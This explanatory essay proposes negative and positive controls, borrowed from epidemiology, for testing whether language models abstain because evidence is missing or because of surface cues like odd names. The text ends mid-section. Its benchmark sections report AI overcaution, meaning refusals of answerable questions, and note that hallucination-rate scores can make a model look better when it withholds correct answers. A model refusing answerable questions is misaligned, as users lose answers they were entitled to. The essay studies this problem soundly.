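# Negative controls for testing why AI models abstain from answering

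## What an abstention score can and cannot show

A language model will usually answer a question whether or not it has anything to base the answer on. Abstention is a reply that declines to give the requested answer, for example by saying "I don't know" or that the evidence is missing. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the word more broadly, to include replies in which a model says it cannot answer and then guesses anyway.

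Developers want models to abstain because the alternative is often a confident falsehood, called a hallucination. An invented drug dose, for example, might do a lot of harm. Standard tests have instead encouraged guessing. If a test counts only right answers, a guess has some chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) takes up an argument by Kalai and colleagues that such scoring reinforces overconfidence during training.

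There are several grounds on which a model might properly decline. The question may be defective, the model may not be confident enough in its answer, or answering may conflict with human values (a request for help with a poison, say). Wen and colleagues put these into a single rule. In slightly simplified notation, the model should abstain if

a < A, or c < C, or h < H

where a is a score for how answerable the question is, c is the model's confidence in its draft answer, h is the fit with human values, and the capitals are thresholds that a designer picks. The rule is an idealisation, and a real chatbot need not contain anything like it, but it makes the trouble with abstention scores easy to see. The word "or" joins the conditions. Someone who sees only that the model abstained cannot tell which condition triggered it, or whether a score was low or a threshold was high. Refusals over values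 are a separate subject, and leaving them out still leaves plenty of ambiguity.

### Questions with no answer

To measure abstention, testers need questions that a model ought to decline. A supplied-text question comes with a passage that the model should answer from, so the tester can remove the evidence by deleting it from the passage. A closed-book question comes without a passage, and the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Testers usually cannot inspect the training data to check whether it contains the evidence, so they have to ask about something that cannot be in it.

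Benchmark builders make such items in many ways. In the table below, the leopard question comes from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) and the *Enneads* question comes from *UAQFact* (Tan, Shao and colleagues, 2025). The other examples are illustrations.

| Kind of item | Example | What would make it answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | The dose of a drug that does not exist | A supplied text that describes the drug |
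| Removed passage | A project's budget, with the paragraph on money cut out | Putting the paragraph back |
| Missing condition | The length of a journey, given the distance but no speed | Adding the speed |
| False premise | "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" | Nothing, short of changing the question |
| Impossible combination | The person who edited the *Enneads* and also acted in *The Sixth Sense* | Naming two works that do share a person |
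| No correct option | A multiple-choice question without its right answer | Restoring the option |
| No known answer | An unsolved scientific question | A discovery |

Invented names are popular partly because they let researchers produce thousands of unanswerable questions quickly. Naturally occurring ones are rare. Tan and colleagues describe how Liu and colleagues built an earlier dataset from a list of false names, which they inserted into templates or used to replace the key name in an answerable question.

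The kinds of unanswerable question differ in ways that an overall score hides. They do not all call for the same reply. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* counts "Leopards don't have wings" as a proper abstention, and for a vague question it accepts a request for clarification. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) separates questions that stay unanswerable whatever context one adds from those that lack a detail. Only the second kind lets a tester remove evidence, restore it and observe how the model responds. AbstentionBench, the collection on which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) tests its models, mixes questions that are unanswerable for six different reasons, so an average score on it combines different skills.

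### One invented drug, four explanations

Suppose a tester makes up a drug called brastovexin and asks a model, without access to outside sources, for the usual adult starting dose. The model replies that it knows of no such drug, and the benchmark scores this as correct. At least four explanations could account for the reply.

The model may have declined to answer because its training left it with no information about brastovexin. In that case, it would give the dose if the tester gave it a leaflet stating the dose.

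Alternatively, the model may have abstained because "brastovexin" is an unusual name. A model can learn to decline whenever a name looks strange, regardless of what other information it has. Such a model would also decline a question about a real but obscure drug whose dose it had learned, and it might decline the brastovexin question even if the prompt included the leaflet. If the fictitious drug had a plain name made of ordinary words, the same model might invent a dose.

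The question may also resemble a known trick. Published tests often ask for the properties of a non-existent thing, and these tests can end up in training data. A model trained on enough of them could learn to link short factual questions on a serious subject, with one unfamiliar proper noun, to a stock reply that it isn't aware of any such thing.

Finally, the model may decline many questions of all kinds. Wen and colleagues cite findings that training models to abstain can make them too conservative, so they refuse questions they should answer. If a model declines six in ten medical questions regardless of content, that general tendency is enough to explain its refusal on brastovexin.

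All four earn the same mark, and a real model could be doing some of each. The second account is hard to separate from the first in a closed-book test, where unfamiliarity is decent evidence of ignorance. A pharmacist who has never come across a drug's name has good grounds for saying that they don't know the dose, and a model could reasonably go by the name too. But unfamiliarity is a proxy, and testers can build cases where it fails, such as the obscure real drug, the bland fictitious one and the leaflet. A model that goes by the strangeness of the name will get those wrong, and an ordinary invented-name test will never reveal it.

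The odd name and the trick format are both surface cues, meaning features of an item's wording or format that go along with unanswerability but do not themselves decide whether the item can be answered. What a tester would like to find instead is evidence-sensitivity. A model has it if it abstains more when someone takes away the evidence for an answer, and less when they restore it, with all else held the same. As a quantity it is a difference between two rates:

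evidence-sensitivity = (abstention rate without the evidence) − (abstention rate with the evidence)

It is hard to hold all else the same. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs factual questions with questions about fictional entities, and checks whether the two differ in essentially nothing but the name. This careful design rules out one explanation for a gap in abstention between the two questions, which is that the model declines everything at a constant rate. But the name and the evidence change together, so either could cause the gap.

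Here, abstaining "for the right reason" means showing a particular pattern of behaviour under controlled changes. The model declines when the evidence is removed, answers when it is restored, and does not switch merely because a name is odder or a format more familiar. No single reply can show this, however well phrased, because the pattern only exists across many items. The pattern also does not settle whether the model has any inner experience of noticing a gap in its knowledge.

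### Declining too much

A program that printed "I don't know" in response to everything would score 100% on a test made only of unanswerable questions. Its failing is false abstention, which means declining a question when the available evidence was enough to answer it, and only answerable questions can expose that. AbstentionBench includes them for this reason, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. Scores that combine the two sides do not fully cure the problem either. The main index of Jackson and colleagues subtracts wrong answers from right ones and gives abstentions zero, and they point out that a model declining every question would have come fourth among the 36 they tested. (No real model came close to doing so. The most reticent still attempted 42% of the questions.)

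Tan and colleagues' results show how much the refusal rate on answerable questions can matter. On the unanswerable half of their English questions, two older OpenAI models refused almost equally often, GPT-4o-mini 85.1% of the time and GPT-4 85.7%. On the answerable half, GPT-4o-mini refused 42.2% and GPT-4 only 22.4%. The gap between the halves is the better basis for comparison, and it was about 43 points for GPT-4o-mini and 63 for GPT-4. Not every refusal on the answerable half was a false abstention, though. In a closed-book test, "answerable" means that an answer exists, but the model may never have learned it, in which case abstaining is reasonable. For example, one of their answerable questions asks who edited the newspaper *Die Rote Fahne* and also appeared in the film *The Eternal Jew* (Rosa Luxemburg is an accepted answer).

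*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, once with the correct option present and once without it, and always with an explicit option to abstain. With the correct option present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing it raised abstention by 5.05 percentage points on average. The differences between models were far larger than this average effect, so the answer-absent scores alone would mostly have measured how readily each model declines to answer. The test is narrow because it used a single prompt and because recognizing that every listed option is wrong is a somewhat different skill from declining an open question. Still, a five-point average increase does not suggest that abstention depended strongly on whether the correct option was present.

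Adding answerable questions to a benchmark is only a partial remedy. If the answerable items concern aspirin and the unanswerable ones concern brastovexin, the abstention rates may differ because of the names. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) makes a similar criticism of several well-known datasets, whose builders wrote the unanswerable items independently of any answerable counterpart. Its own linguistic puzzles come in pairs that are identical except that the unsolvable version is missing one example needed for the solution.

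### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models independently, publishes the most current figures on how models behave when they do not know something. Its test began as the one that Jackson and colleagues built. The present version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics. It is closed-book, and every question has an answer. In the design that Jackson and colleagues describe, the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines what the firm calls the hallucination rate:

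incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

In other words, it is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on November 17, reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These gaps make a large practical difference to users who would be harmed by wrong answers.

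The rate is much less informative about why a model abstains. Argon, for example, answered about 48% of the questions correctly. Of the 52 it missed in every hundred, a 4% rate means that it gave a wrong answer to about two. The other fifty or so were partial answers or refusals, and the rate doesn't show how many of the refused questions Argon could have answered. It also rewards false abstention, because each time a model withholds an answer that would have been right, the denominator grows while the numerator stays the same, so the rate falls and the model looks better.

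There is a faint hint that something like this may be happening. When Argon came out in September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that the model's accuracy on the older version of the test was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, a Google model that scored 23 points lower than Argon on the firm's general index of ability. Argon may have learned fewer facts of this kind, or it may have known them and abstained. The same report put Argon's guessing rate on the older version at 15%. On the revised question set its rate was 4%, while the rate for GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of 6.2) barely changed, from 51% to 50%. The firm warns against comparing the two versions directly, and more generally, a guessing rate depends on both the model and the questions.

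A high rate is just as hard to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses often about obscure facts, but the test has no items in which a passage lacks the answer or a drug does not exist, and the model might still decline reliably in those cases. A rate of 4% could come from a model that accurately tracks what information it has or from one with a strong habit of declining. To separate these explanations, a tester has to vary the evidence while holding the cues fixed, then vary the cues while holding the evidence fixed. Epidemiologists call the second kind of comparison a negative control, meaning one in which the supposed cause cannot be at work, so any effect must come from something else.

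## How negative controls work in epidemiology

Epidemiologists study the causes of disease in populations, and they often cannot run experiments. For example, they cannot withhold flu vaccine from half of a country's pensioners for a decade. Instead, they compare people who chose to have the vaccine with people who did not, but the two groups also differ in many other ways. A tester who compares questions about aspirin with questions about brastovexin has much the same problem.

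### Confounding

Confounding is a mixing of the effect of interest with that of something else that varies along with the supposed cause. Suppose that a flu vaccine is entirely useless. Over some period, frail people have a 5% chance of dying and robust people a 0.5% chance. Frail people find it harder to get to a clinic, so they make up only 10% of the vaccinated group but 30% of the unvaccinated one. The death rates are then

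vaccinated: 0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.95%

unvaccinated: 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 1.85%

Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative risk of 0.51. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference, so the useless vaccine appears to cut deaths by about half.

If the researchers know who is frail, they can compare people who are equally frail, and the difference disappears. But they can only adjust for what somebody measured, and a database of diagnoses may contain little information about frailty.

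Epidemiologists draw such situations as causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Here X is the exposure, or supposed cause (vaccination), Y is the outcome (death during the flu season), and U is an unmeasured common cause (frailty). One arrow runs from U to X because frailty affects who gets the vaccine, and another runs from U to Y because frail people die more often. Whether an arrow also runs from X to Y is in dispute. Even without one, X and Y can be correlated because U affects both.

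### Leaving out the active ingredient

To test whether a plant extract kills bacteria, a biologist treats one dish with the extract and a second with the same liquid without it. If the bacteria die in both, something other than the extract is killing them, perhaps the solvent or a dirty dish. The second dish is a negative control. *Negative control outcomes* (Wonder, 2016), which reproduces the opening of a viewpoint from the medical journal *JAMA*, mentions two variants, in which the experimenter inactivates the ingredient or looks for an effect that the supposed mechanism could not produce.

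Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen brought negative controls into population research under that name in a 2010 paper titled *Negative controls*. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) traces the reasoning back to Bradford Hill's older criterion of specificity, which holds that a real cause should be linked to particular effects and not to everything at once. An epidemiologist cannot take the active ingredient out of a vaccine that people have already had, but the same data may contain a comparison in which that ingredient is missing.

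A negative control replaces either the exposure (the supposed cause) or the outcome in the main analysis. A negative control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect but that is open to the same bias as the original outcome. A negative control exposure is one that cannot produce the outcome but is open to the same bias as the original exposure. The researcher reruns the main analysis with the replacement, and any association that turns up cannot be the effect of interest.

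### Deaths before the flu arrived

Observational studies used to report that older people who had the flu vaccine were far less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) examined how much of this difference arose because healthier people were more likely to get the vaccine. The study followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over for eight years and compared death rates before, during and after each flu season.

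The vaccine can prevent flu deaths only while flu is circulating, so deaths before the season (W) work as a control outcome. In the causal diagram, arrows run from frailty (U) to both W and death during the season, but no arrow runs from vaccination (X) to W. If vaccinated people still die less often before the season, the likely explanation is confounding by frailty.

| Period | Relative risk of death, vaccinated against unvaccinated (95% interval) | Relative risk of pneumonia hospitalisation (95% interval) |
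|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During it | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After it | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Before flu season, when there was no flu for the vaccine to prevent, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. This apparent benefit shrank once flu arrived, although a working vaccine should have made it grow. The researchers concluded that the bias before the season was large enough to account for all of the apparent benefit during it.

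They also tried the standard remedy, adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records. This moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods, so the vaccine looked even more protective, including before there was any flu. Without the control, a reader might well have trusted the adjusted estimate more than the raw one.

*Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias*, a systematic review, describes a dispute over whether pre-season deaths are a fair control. Hak and colleagues suggested that some flu circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine could prevent a few of those deaths. Nichol and colleagues objected that vaccination is common among frail patients, which counts against the idea that a frail, unvaccinated minority produces the pattern. But when Wong and colleagues reanalysed one of the databases with a technique that imitates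 random assignment, the off-season benefit disappeared, which is fairly strong support for the bias explanation. A little early flu also would not easily explain why the benefit was larger before the season than during it.

A negative control can expose bias in a study even when the vaccine has a small real effect. In *Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, Baxter, Ray and Fireman (2010) also found a sign of bias, since vaccinated people had a lower risk of hospitalisation for pneumonia and flu before the flu season. But the association grew stronger when flu arrived, and from this they estimated that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of these hospitalisations in people aged 65 and over (95% interval 3.3% to 13.5%). They found no significant effect on hospitalisation for heart disease, stroke or injury, which a flu vaccine would be expected to affect little or not at all.

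### Exposures that could not be the cause

Future exposure can also serve as a negative control, because pollution cannot cause hospital visits that happened the day before. *Fine Particulate Matter Components and Emergency Department Visits*, a study of the St. Louis area, tested whether the next day's pollution was associated with emergency visits after the models accounted for pollution on the relevant days. It found such associations for several pollutants. For example, the next day's ozone level helped predict visits for heart failure. The researchers took this as a sign that an unmeasured factor was still affecting the results or that the statistical model was wrong. Stricter control for temperature made little difference. But the association between organic carbon and cardiovascular visits, which had also failed the next-day check, nearly disappeared when the researchers added a second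 group of pollutants to the model.

*Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US* uses pollution after a person's death in the same way, together with a control outcome. It compares the day of each death with other days in the same month for the same person. This cancels out age, income, smoking history and anything else that stays constant, so the controls are meant to detect confounders that vary from day to day.

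Parents provide a different kind of control exposure. Children whose mothers smoked in pregnancy tend to weigh less at birth, and *Partner smoking and maternal cotinine during pregnancy* lists many later problems that researchers have also linked to it, including delayed development and substance use. Smoking in the womb might cause all of these. But families in which the mother smokes also differ in income, habits and genes. The father's smoking goes along with many of the same family circumstances, and it barely reaches the womb. (*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes the effect of passive smoking here as tiny next to that of the mother's own.)

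For this control, X is the mother's smoking, Y is the child's outcome, Z is the father's smoking and U is the family circumstances. Arrows run from U to X, Y and Z, but none runs directly from Z to Y. Researchers compare the association between X and Y with the association between Z and Y. A much larger association for the mother's smoking strengthens the case that it affects the child's outcome (Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith, 2017, *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*).

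Using the father's smoking as a negative control has supported the claim that a mother's smoking lowers her baby's birth weight, but undermined the claims that it causes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and later obesity in the child. *Do natural experiments have an important future* reports that in a large British birth cohort, the mother's smoking was strongly associated with lower birth weight and the father's was not, which fits an effect in the womb. For ADHD, the two associations were equally strong, and the father's held even among children whose mothers did not smoke. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* reports a similar contrast between birth weight and later obesity.

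The father's smoking can be a misleading control because smokers often live with smokers. Suppose that some circumstance U, such as having friends who smoke, makes both parents more likely to smoke but has no other influence on birth weight. Fathers who smoke will then tend to have lighter babies because their partners smoke, and the control will wrongly suggest that the estimated effect of the mother's smoking is confounded. Trang, Bazelier and colleagues (2026) discuss the general problem in *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs*. If U affects X (the mother's smoking) but not Y (birth weight), the analyst should hold X fixed while examining Z (the father's smoking). Since nobody knows what U affects, they suggest running the analysis both with and without adjusting for X, and treating agreement between the two results as reassuring.

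Negative controls can detect biases other than confounding. *Negative Controls to Detect Selection Bias and Measurement Bias in Epidemiologic Studies* (Arnold, Ercumen and colleagues, 2016) collects examples in which researchers were concerned about who entered a study or how well people remembered things.

| Main question | Negative control | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Does a cholera vaccine prevent cholera? | Outcome: diarrhoea that tested negative for cholera | 58% protection against cholera, no association with other diarrhoea |
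| Do bacteria in seawater give swimmers diarrhoea? | Exposure: the same bacteria counts, matched to beachgoers who stayed out of the water | Odds ratio of 1.74 for swimmers who swallowed water, 1.00 for non-swimmers |
| Do certain common drugs raise the risk of pneumonia? | Exposure: a type of antidepressant that cannot cause pneumonia | An association with the antidepressant too |
| Do childhood infections lead to multiple sclerosis? | Exposure: a broken arm, concussion or tonsillectomy in childhood | Associations with these as well, perhaps because patients recall their childhoods more thoroughly |

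### The two conditions

Bots and colleagues, following Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, state two conditions that a negative control must meet.

1. It has no causal link to the variable of interest. A control outcome must not be an effect of the exposure, and a control exposure must not be a cause of the outcome.
2. It shares the bias structure of the variable it replaces. The same sources of bias that act on the relation under study must also act on the control.

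For the formal version, Bots and colleagues point to a review by Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2020). Leaving out anything that the researchers have measured and adjusted for, it comes to roughly this. Let W(x) be the value that the control outcome would take if someone set the exposure to x. A control outcome then satisfies

W(x) = W for every x, and W ⊥ X | U

The first part says that changing the exposure would leave W as it was. In the second, the sign ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar means "with the following held fixed". Among equally frail people, knowing who had the vaccine gives no information about who died before the season. For a control exposure Z, the counterpart is

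Y(x, z) = Y(x) for every x and z, and Y ⊥ Z | U, X

so that setting Z makes no difference to the outcome once X is set, and Z carries no information about Y among people with the same U and the same X. In both cases U must be the same U that confounds the main relation, and it must actually influence the control. A control that U does not touch would satisfy the equations and detect nothing.

The invented vaccine example shows why this works. Among frail people, 5% died whether or not they were vaccinated, and among robust people, 0.5% did. Vaccination was associated with death only because the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups had different proportions of frail people. If W and X are independent at every level of U but associated in the whole population, the association must come from U.

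Researchers can often defend the first condition with outside knowledge. For example, causes do not come after their effects, and drug trials may already have ruled out a side effect. No one can test the second condition directly, because it concerns unmeasured factors. *Effect of Maternal Prepregnancy/Early‐Pregnancy Body Mass Index and Pregnancy Smoking and Alcohol*, which uses fathers as controls in a study of congenital heart disease, states a demanding version of this condition, that the confounders must influence the exposure in mothers and fathers in the same direction and to a similar degree. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers using negative controls in which only 4.3% explained why they assumed a shared bias structure.

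The conditions are also often hard to meet together. The more closely a control resembles the real exposure or outcome, the more likely it is to share its biases, but the harder it is to be sure that the causal link is absent. Deaths in the weeks just before the flu season closely resemble deaths during it, which is why Hak and colleagues could argue that flu had caused some of them. One compromise is to use the main outcome itself, at a time when the exposure could not produce it. Trang and colleagues give the example of seizures with fever, which a flu vaccine might trigger soon after the injection but not 8 to 14 days later. Parents watching their child closely after the injection would still report a seizure in the second week.

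### What a control result licenses

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, show that researchers need one justification for treating a study as sound when its control result is null, meaning no association, and a separate one for treating it as unsound when the result is non-null.

What researchers want to know is whether the main relation satisfies exchangeability. In the vaccine case this means that the two groups would have died at the same rate had both gone without the vaccine, and likewise had both received it. They cannot check that directly. They can check whether the control relation shows an association, and since they know it is not causal, any association there is bias. What they may conclude depends on which of two implications holds:

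- A **null** result is informative if *an unbiased control relation implies an unbiased main relation*.
- A **non-null** result is informative if *an unbiased main relation implies an unbiased control relation*. The researcher reasons backwards: the control is biased, so the main relation must be too.

Neither implication follows from the other. The first holds only if every bias that affects the main relation also affects the control, and the second only if the control has no biases of its own.

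The pre-season comparison in the flu study could mislead in two ways. If people who get the vaccine also avoid crowded rooms in winter, they would have fewer flu deaths but no fewer deaths before the season. A null result before the season would then have wrongly suggested that there was no confounding during it. Alternatively, the only confounding might have come from people who were already dying in the autumn, skipped the vaccine, and all died before the flu arrived. That would badly bias the pre-season comparison without biasing the one during the season. However, vaccinated people were still 26% less likely to die after the season, which is evidence against this second possibility.

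Many real controls satisfy one implication better than the other. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) discusses a study of whether cholesterol-lowering statins cause diabetes, which used stomach ulcers as a control outcome. People on statins may see doctors more often, giving doctors more chances to notice diabetes. Ulcers are usually found because they hurt, whereas doctors often find diabetes by screening people who feel well, so ulcers would pick up only part of the bias. The paper concludes that such an imperfect match is useful if an association appears, but that finding none does not rule out the bias.

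A null result can mislead even when the control is well chosen, because two biases in opposite directions may cancel or the study may be too small to detect any bias. *Spotlight influenza*, a Finnish study that used off-season hospitalisation as its control outcome, considered remaining confounding unlikely whenever the 95% interval for the adjusted estimate included 1. Stating this rule openly is better than deciding afterwards, but an imprecise study will pass it easily because its intervals are wide. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the main relation, so even a very precise null does not rule out a large bias unless one knows how the sizes of the two biases are related.

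A non-null result shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify it. Arnold and colleagues say the antidepressant result in the pneumonia study could reflect how hospital patients entered the study, ordinary confounding, or both. The bias may also be too small to matter for the main result, and it can coexist with a genuine effect, as the work of Baxter and colleagues illustrates. Some methods use the control to correct the main estimate, but they require stronger assumptions.

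### Negative controls in randomised trials

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so frailty cannot influence who receives it. This removes the arrow from U to X and, with it, confounding of the assignment. Negative controls may still be useful in such trials for detecting other biases.

Randomisation does not prevent bias that arises after treatment is assigned. Participants who know which treatment they received may behave differently, and so may the people who record the results. This can lead to detection bias, meaning systematic differences between groups in how outcomes are identified. In the diagram, an arrow now runs from the treatment to U, and another from U to the *recorded* outcome, which can differ from the true one. Núñez and Matthews give the example of a trial that randomly assigned people to wear surgical masks in public and asked them about respiratory symptoms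 14 days later. The mask group reported fewer symptoms, but its members knew they were wearing masks, and the benefit was largest among those who already believed that masks worked. Someone who feels protected may attribute a sore throat to dry air and not report it.

Arnold and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers gave some households safe water storage and chlorine, then asked caregivers how often their children had diarrhoea. The researchers worried about courtesy bias: families who had received help and heard a lot about child health might under-report illness to please the visitors. So they also asked about skin rashes and ear infections, which cleaner drinking water could not plausibly prevent but which a polite caregiver might also under-report. Reported diarrhoea fell by 36%, while reported rashes and ear infections did not fall, which makes the diarrhoea result more believable.

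Arnold and colleagues caution that the control can miss this bias. A caregiver may well understand that the chlorine is meant to stop diarrhoea and has nothing to do with ears. They would then give a biased answer about diarrhoea but report ear infections truthfully, and the control would not detect the bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold's first implication would fail in this case.

The most familiar negative control in medicine is the placebo. *Negative control outcomes* explains that a placebo is a control exposure, which leaves out the essential ingredient but is open to the same biases, because patients and doctors who cannot tell it from the drug will have the same hopes for both. Comparing the drug with a placebo therefore removes the effect of those hopes, which would remain in a comparison with no treatment.

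An evaluation of an AI model is also an experiment, and in some respects a better one than a clinical trial, because the tester decides which questions include the evidence and can give the same model both versions. But it resembles an unblinded trial more than a placebo-controlled one, because deleting a paragraph removes the evidence and also shortens the passage, and may leave an abrupt join. With random assignment, the tester can conclude that the change in the text caused the change in abstention, but not which part of the change was responsible. To find that out, the tester needs something like a placebo, an edit that alters the surface of the text in the same way but leaves the evidence intact.

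### Positive controls

A test that cannot detect any effect will pass every negative control. If the biologist had used a strain of bacteria that nothing could kill, the bacteria would have survived both with and without the extract. The biologist therefore adds a third dish with a disinfectant known to work. This is a positive control, a condition in which a known effect must appear if the test works.

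OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from a collaboration of researchers who work with health records, treats negative and positive controls as research questions with known answers. A sound method should find no effect for a negative control and an effect for a positive one. In the research on parents who smoke, birth weight can serve as a positive control because its link with the mother's smoking is already known. If a new dataset didn't show that link, it would be sensible to conclude that its smoking records were poor. Finding no link between smoking and obesity in the same data would then be very weak evidence that no link exists.

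Bots and colleagues recommend positive controls particularly for biases that push results towards zero, which negative controls are often bad at detecting. The standard example is inaccurate recording. If a database confuses smokers with non-smokers, its estimates of smoking's real effects shrink, but a negative control still shows no effect, as expected, and so doesn't reveal the error.

A test of abstention would have the same weakness. A model that declines every question would pass a negative control for the oddness of names, because it treats odd and plain names alike. Easy, answerable questions can be used as a positive control to identify such a model.

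## How negative controls fail in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have documented at least seven ways a negative control can mislead, several of them in published studies. Even careful researchers can run into these problems, and all of them can also occur in tests of language models.

### A bias that the control does not share

Researchers rarely explain why their control would share the suspected bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, 43.5% of which did not even name the bias. Readers can't judge a control without knowing the suspected bias, because the same control can be good for one bias and useless for another.

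Núñez and Matthews describe a study of people with chronic kidney disease and high blood potassium who had been taking a type of drug that raises potassium. Those who continued the drug were more likely to have high potassium again than those who stopped. The drug may have caused this, but doctors also test the blood of people on such a drug more often. High potassium usually has no symptoms, so more tests will find more cases.

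The investigators used bone fractures as their control outcome. Someone with a broken leg goes to hospital whether or not a doctor has been monitoring their blood, so fractures could be equally common in both groups even if the entire difference in potassium came from extra testing. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another laboratory result, such as cholesterol, that doctors would often check in the same patients and that the drug should not affect.

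Whether a control shares a bias also depends on the design of the study. Trang and colleagues discuss a study of COVID-19 vaccines that compared different periods in the same person's life and used hip fractures as a control. People's use of health care changed during the pandemic, which would have affected how both hip fractures and side effects were recorded. If the researchers had instead compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people on the same dates, both groups would have been at the same stage of the pandemic. Anyone who reused hip fractures as the control in this second design would have got a null result that seemed reassuring but was uninformative.

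### Controls that were not null

Drug-safety researchers often test their methods on lists of drug-harm pairs known to be linked or unlinked. A widely used list comes from the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP). According to *Leveraging the Variability of Pharmacovigilance Disproportionality Analyses to Improve Signal Detection Performances*, the list covers 181 drugs and four outcomes (kidney injury, liver injury, heart attack and gastrointestinal bleeding), with 165 true pairs and 234 false ones, which are the negative controls.

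Bots and colleagues cite a 2016 audit that searched the medical literature for signs that the drugs in these controls might cause the harms. Of the 233 negative controls in the 2013 version, 21 failed OMOP's criteria. For another 19, the auditors found case reports or observational evidence of a link. In total, 40 (17%) were wrong or possibly wrong. Case reports are weak evidence, so some of the 19 may still be valid. But OMOP handled such reports oddly, counting a pair supported only by case reports as a positive control if a particular textbook cited them and as a negative control if it didn't.

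One entry looks doubtful even without a literature search. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events* notes that the antibiotic gatifloxacin is a negative control for acute liver injury, while six closely related antibiotics are positive controls. Related drugs do not always have the same side effects, but a researcher would want a good reason to believe that gatifloxacin is the exception.

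Errors of this kind make good methods look bad. If all 40 doubtful pairs were real links, a perfect method would flag every one of them, and its measured false-alarm rate would be 17%. In a single study, a control that isn't really null can lead researchers to mistake a real effect for bias and discard a sound result.

*Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* calls choosing negative controls particularly challenging because knowledge of drug safety keeps changing. For its own list, it uses an outcome as a negative control only if no drug in the same class has that outcome on its label as a side effect. This rule is stricter and would probably have kept gatifloxacin off the list. But it still relies on someone having noticed the side effect, and for a new drug there may have been little time to do so.

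### Biases that cancel

A control can meet both of the conditions in the previous section and still show nothing, because two biases pull in opposite directions. Penning de Vries and Groenwold use a model with two hidden common causes in which this is easy to see. In simplified notation, the bias in each comparison is

main outcome: a₁ + a₂

control outcome: b₁a₁ + b₂a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are the parts of the difference in the main outcome due to the first and second hidden factors. The multipliers b₁ and b₂ are each factor's effect on the control outcome divided by its effect on the main outcome.

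An example with invented numbers again uses a useless flu vaccine. Vaccinated people are less frail, which gives them 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 during the flu season. More of them also live in care homes, where infections spread, and this gives them 1 extra death per 1,000. The vaccine therefore appears to prevent one death per 1,000 (−2 + 1 = −1). Before the season, frailty matters half as much as it does during it (b₁ = 0.5), while care homes matter just as much as they do during it (b₂ = 1). The control comparison gives 0.5 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = 0, so the researchers see no sign of bias.

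Both hidden factors affect the control here, so the sources of bias overlap completely. The control fails because the factors affect it in different proportions. The researchers could reveal the effect of frailty by rerunning the control separately for care home residents and non-residents, but they would have little reason to do so unless they suspected that care homes mattered.

Some methods correct the main estimate by subtracting the control's association from it. In this example, they would subtract zero and leave the error unchanged. Penning de Vries and Groenwold also simulated a correction that uses two negative controls. When its assumptions failed, it sometimes gave a worse estimate than no correction.

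### Too few cases

In *Applying two approaches to detect unmeasured confounding due to time-varying variables*, Bots, Belitser and colleagues (2024) studied whether COVID-19 vaccines cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. They compared the 28 days after each dose with a 60-day period before the first dose in the same people. Their control outcome was otitis externa, or swimmer's ear. It shares some risk factors with myocarditis, including a weakened immune system, and they found no reports linking it to the vaccines.

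The five databases covered 29.6 million vaccinated people, and the analysis included 31,373 cases of swimmer's ear. The control result for the second dose of the Pfizer vaccine was very precise, with a rate after the dose 1.00 times the rate in the comparison period (95% interval 0.96 to 1.03). Few people received a third dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, and fewer than five cases occurred in the 28 days after it, so the ratio of 0.73 had a wide interval (0.23 to 2.31).

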